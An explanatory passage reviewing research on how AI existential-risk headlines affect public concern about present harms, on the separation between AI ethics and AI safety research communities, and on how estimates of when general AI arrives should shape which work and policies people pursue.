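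They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how large their impact would be.

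| Rating, after headlines about existential risk | Scale | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, first experiment | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, third experiment | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, first experiment | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| Impact of present harms, second experiment | 1–10 | −0.42 |
| Impact of present harms, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.11 |

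The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. The −0.42 suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The larger third experiment did not repeat that result, and found a small rise that could easily be chance. People in that experiment also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

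This is good evidence that ordinary readers do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between present and long-term harms. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The study is much weaker evidence about money or parliamentary time, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a minister with time for only one AI bill may have to choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage.

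Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have engaged little with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it brought the two together. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning the papers did little of either. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined ideas from both fields without engaging much with the other field's positions, 59 seriously tried to connect the fields, and 32 confronted the other field's approach. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

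"Disengaged" may make this sound too deliberate, since a paper on detecting bias in loan decisions may have no reason to mention superintelligence. The scores are also uncertain. The two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves and at first agreed only modestly with the language model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check.

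Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped co-authorship among everyone who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also stress that links between the two communities depend on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one side to the other. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the split. By their keyword count, 51% of these authors had touched on both subjects.

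These studies show that the two fields are separate, but not that they compete. Both could grow while ignoring each other, and neither study tracked funding. Separation does cause harm when one field's remedy creates a problem that the other field works on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language in models can bias them against marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that would catch this by checking both whether a model resists attempts to make it misbehave and whether it treats groups fairly. They also suggest that safety researchers' methods for examining a model's internals could help with the audits that ethics researchers want.

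Auditing should be an easy place to start connecting AI safety and AI ethics, because researchers in both fields already complain that tests of AI often fail to measure what they are meant to. Yet among the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety dealt with public oversight, and only 1 of the 21 from ethics did.

### Work that gains or loses value with the distance

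Some work is useful whether general intelligence is near or far, but much more useful in one case than the other. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to foresee what it will look like. Somebody who spends a decade on a specific defence may therefore find that it was the wrong one or that others would have built it anyway. This is a reason to leave specific research until later.

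Other work is better done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon. Training helps people for the rest of their careers, and recruits can recruit others. Research that must be done in many successive stages also needs an early start, because extra staff cannot do the tenth stage before the ninth. Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research later, while an hour spent building the movement might produce a hundred hours of future work.

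Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Someone who followed his advice and spent ten years recruiting probably did well, since those recruits are at work now, but putting off a long chain of research until the 2030s may leave it too late. Ord allowed exceptions, including early research to find out whether a risk was credible.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends leaning somewhat towards early dates, when people will be least prepared, without abandoning slow projects. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the expected value of writing a book by only about a fifth.

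Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Telling school pupils about AI safety, or supporting a candidate for junior political office, is worth much less if this happens by 2027. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are worth most if it happens that early. Experienced researchers may reduce the risk of AI takeover most by preparing for early dates, and funders by preparing for somewhat later ones, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Forethought describes the note as rough. Its conclusions depend partly on estimates of how good the future would be in each case, which nobody can check, but the examples are convincing without them.

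One mistake listed in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. People can make this mistake when they say a project makes sense "regardless" of when AGI arrives without checking whether it would be worthwhile for several possible arrival dates.

### What a shared list leaves out

Even work that everybody supports has to compete for money, so audits could be useful whether general intelligence is near or far and still not be the best use of a government's AI budget.

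A list that two sides agree on also tends to omit whatever one side considers essential and the other harmful. The shared policies in *Asterisk* don't limit how capable AI may become, and they don't address biased software or lost jobs. Someone who thinks general intelligence is two years away may believe that a limit on capability matters more than everything on the list, while someone who thinks it is fifty years away may believe the same about jobs.

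Futurists and presentists can sometimes both do better by splitting a budget between their preferred projects than by spending it all on work they both value. Suppose a futurist values research on verifying an AI treaty at 10, audits at 4 and medical tools at 0, while a presentist values medical tools at 10, audits at 4 and the treaty research at 0. If they spend the whole budget on audits, each gets 4. If they split it equally between treaty research and medical tools, and half the money does half the good, each gets 5. Audits would be better for both only if each valued them above 5. Baum expects people who disagree about AI's effects to use ordinary political methods, including trading favours.

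People who disagree about how far away general intelligence is can agree to support each other's preferred work if neither side objects to it. The agreement breaks down when one side thinks the other's preferred work is dangerous, for instance if one wants to cap AI capabilities and the other wants to subsidise the leading models. They then have to go back to arguing about how far away general intelligence is and how much harm it would do.
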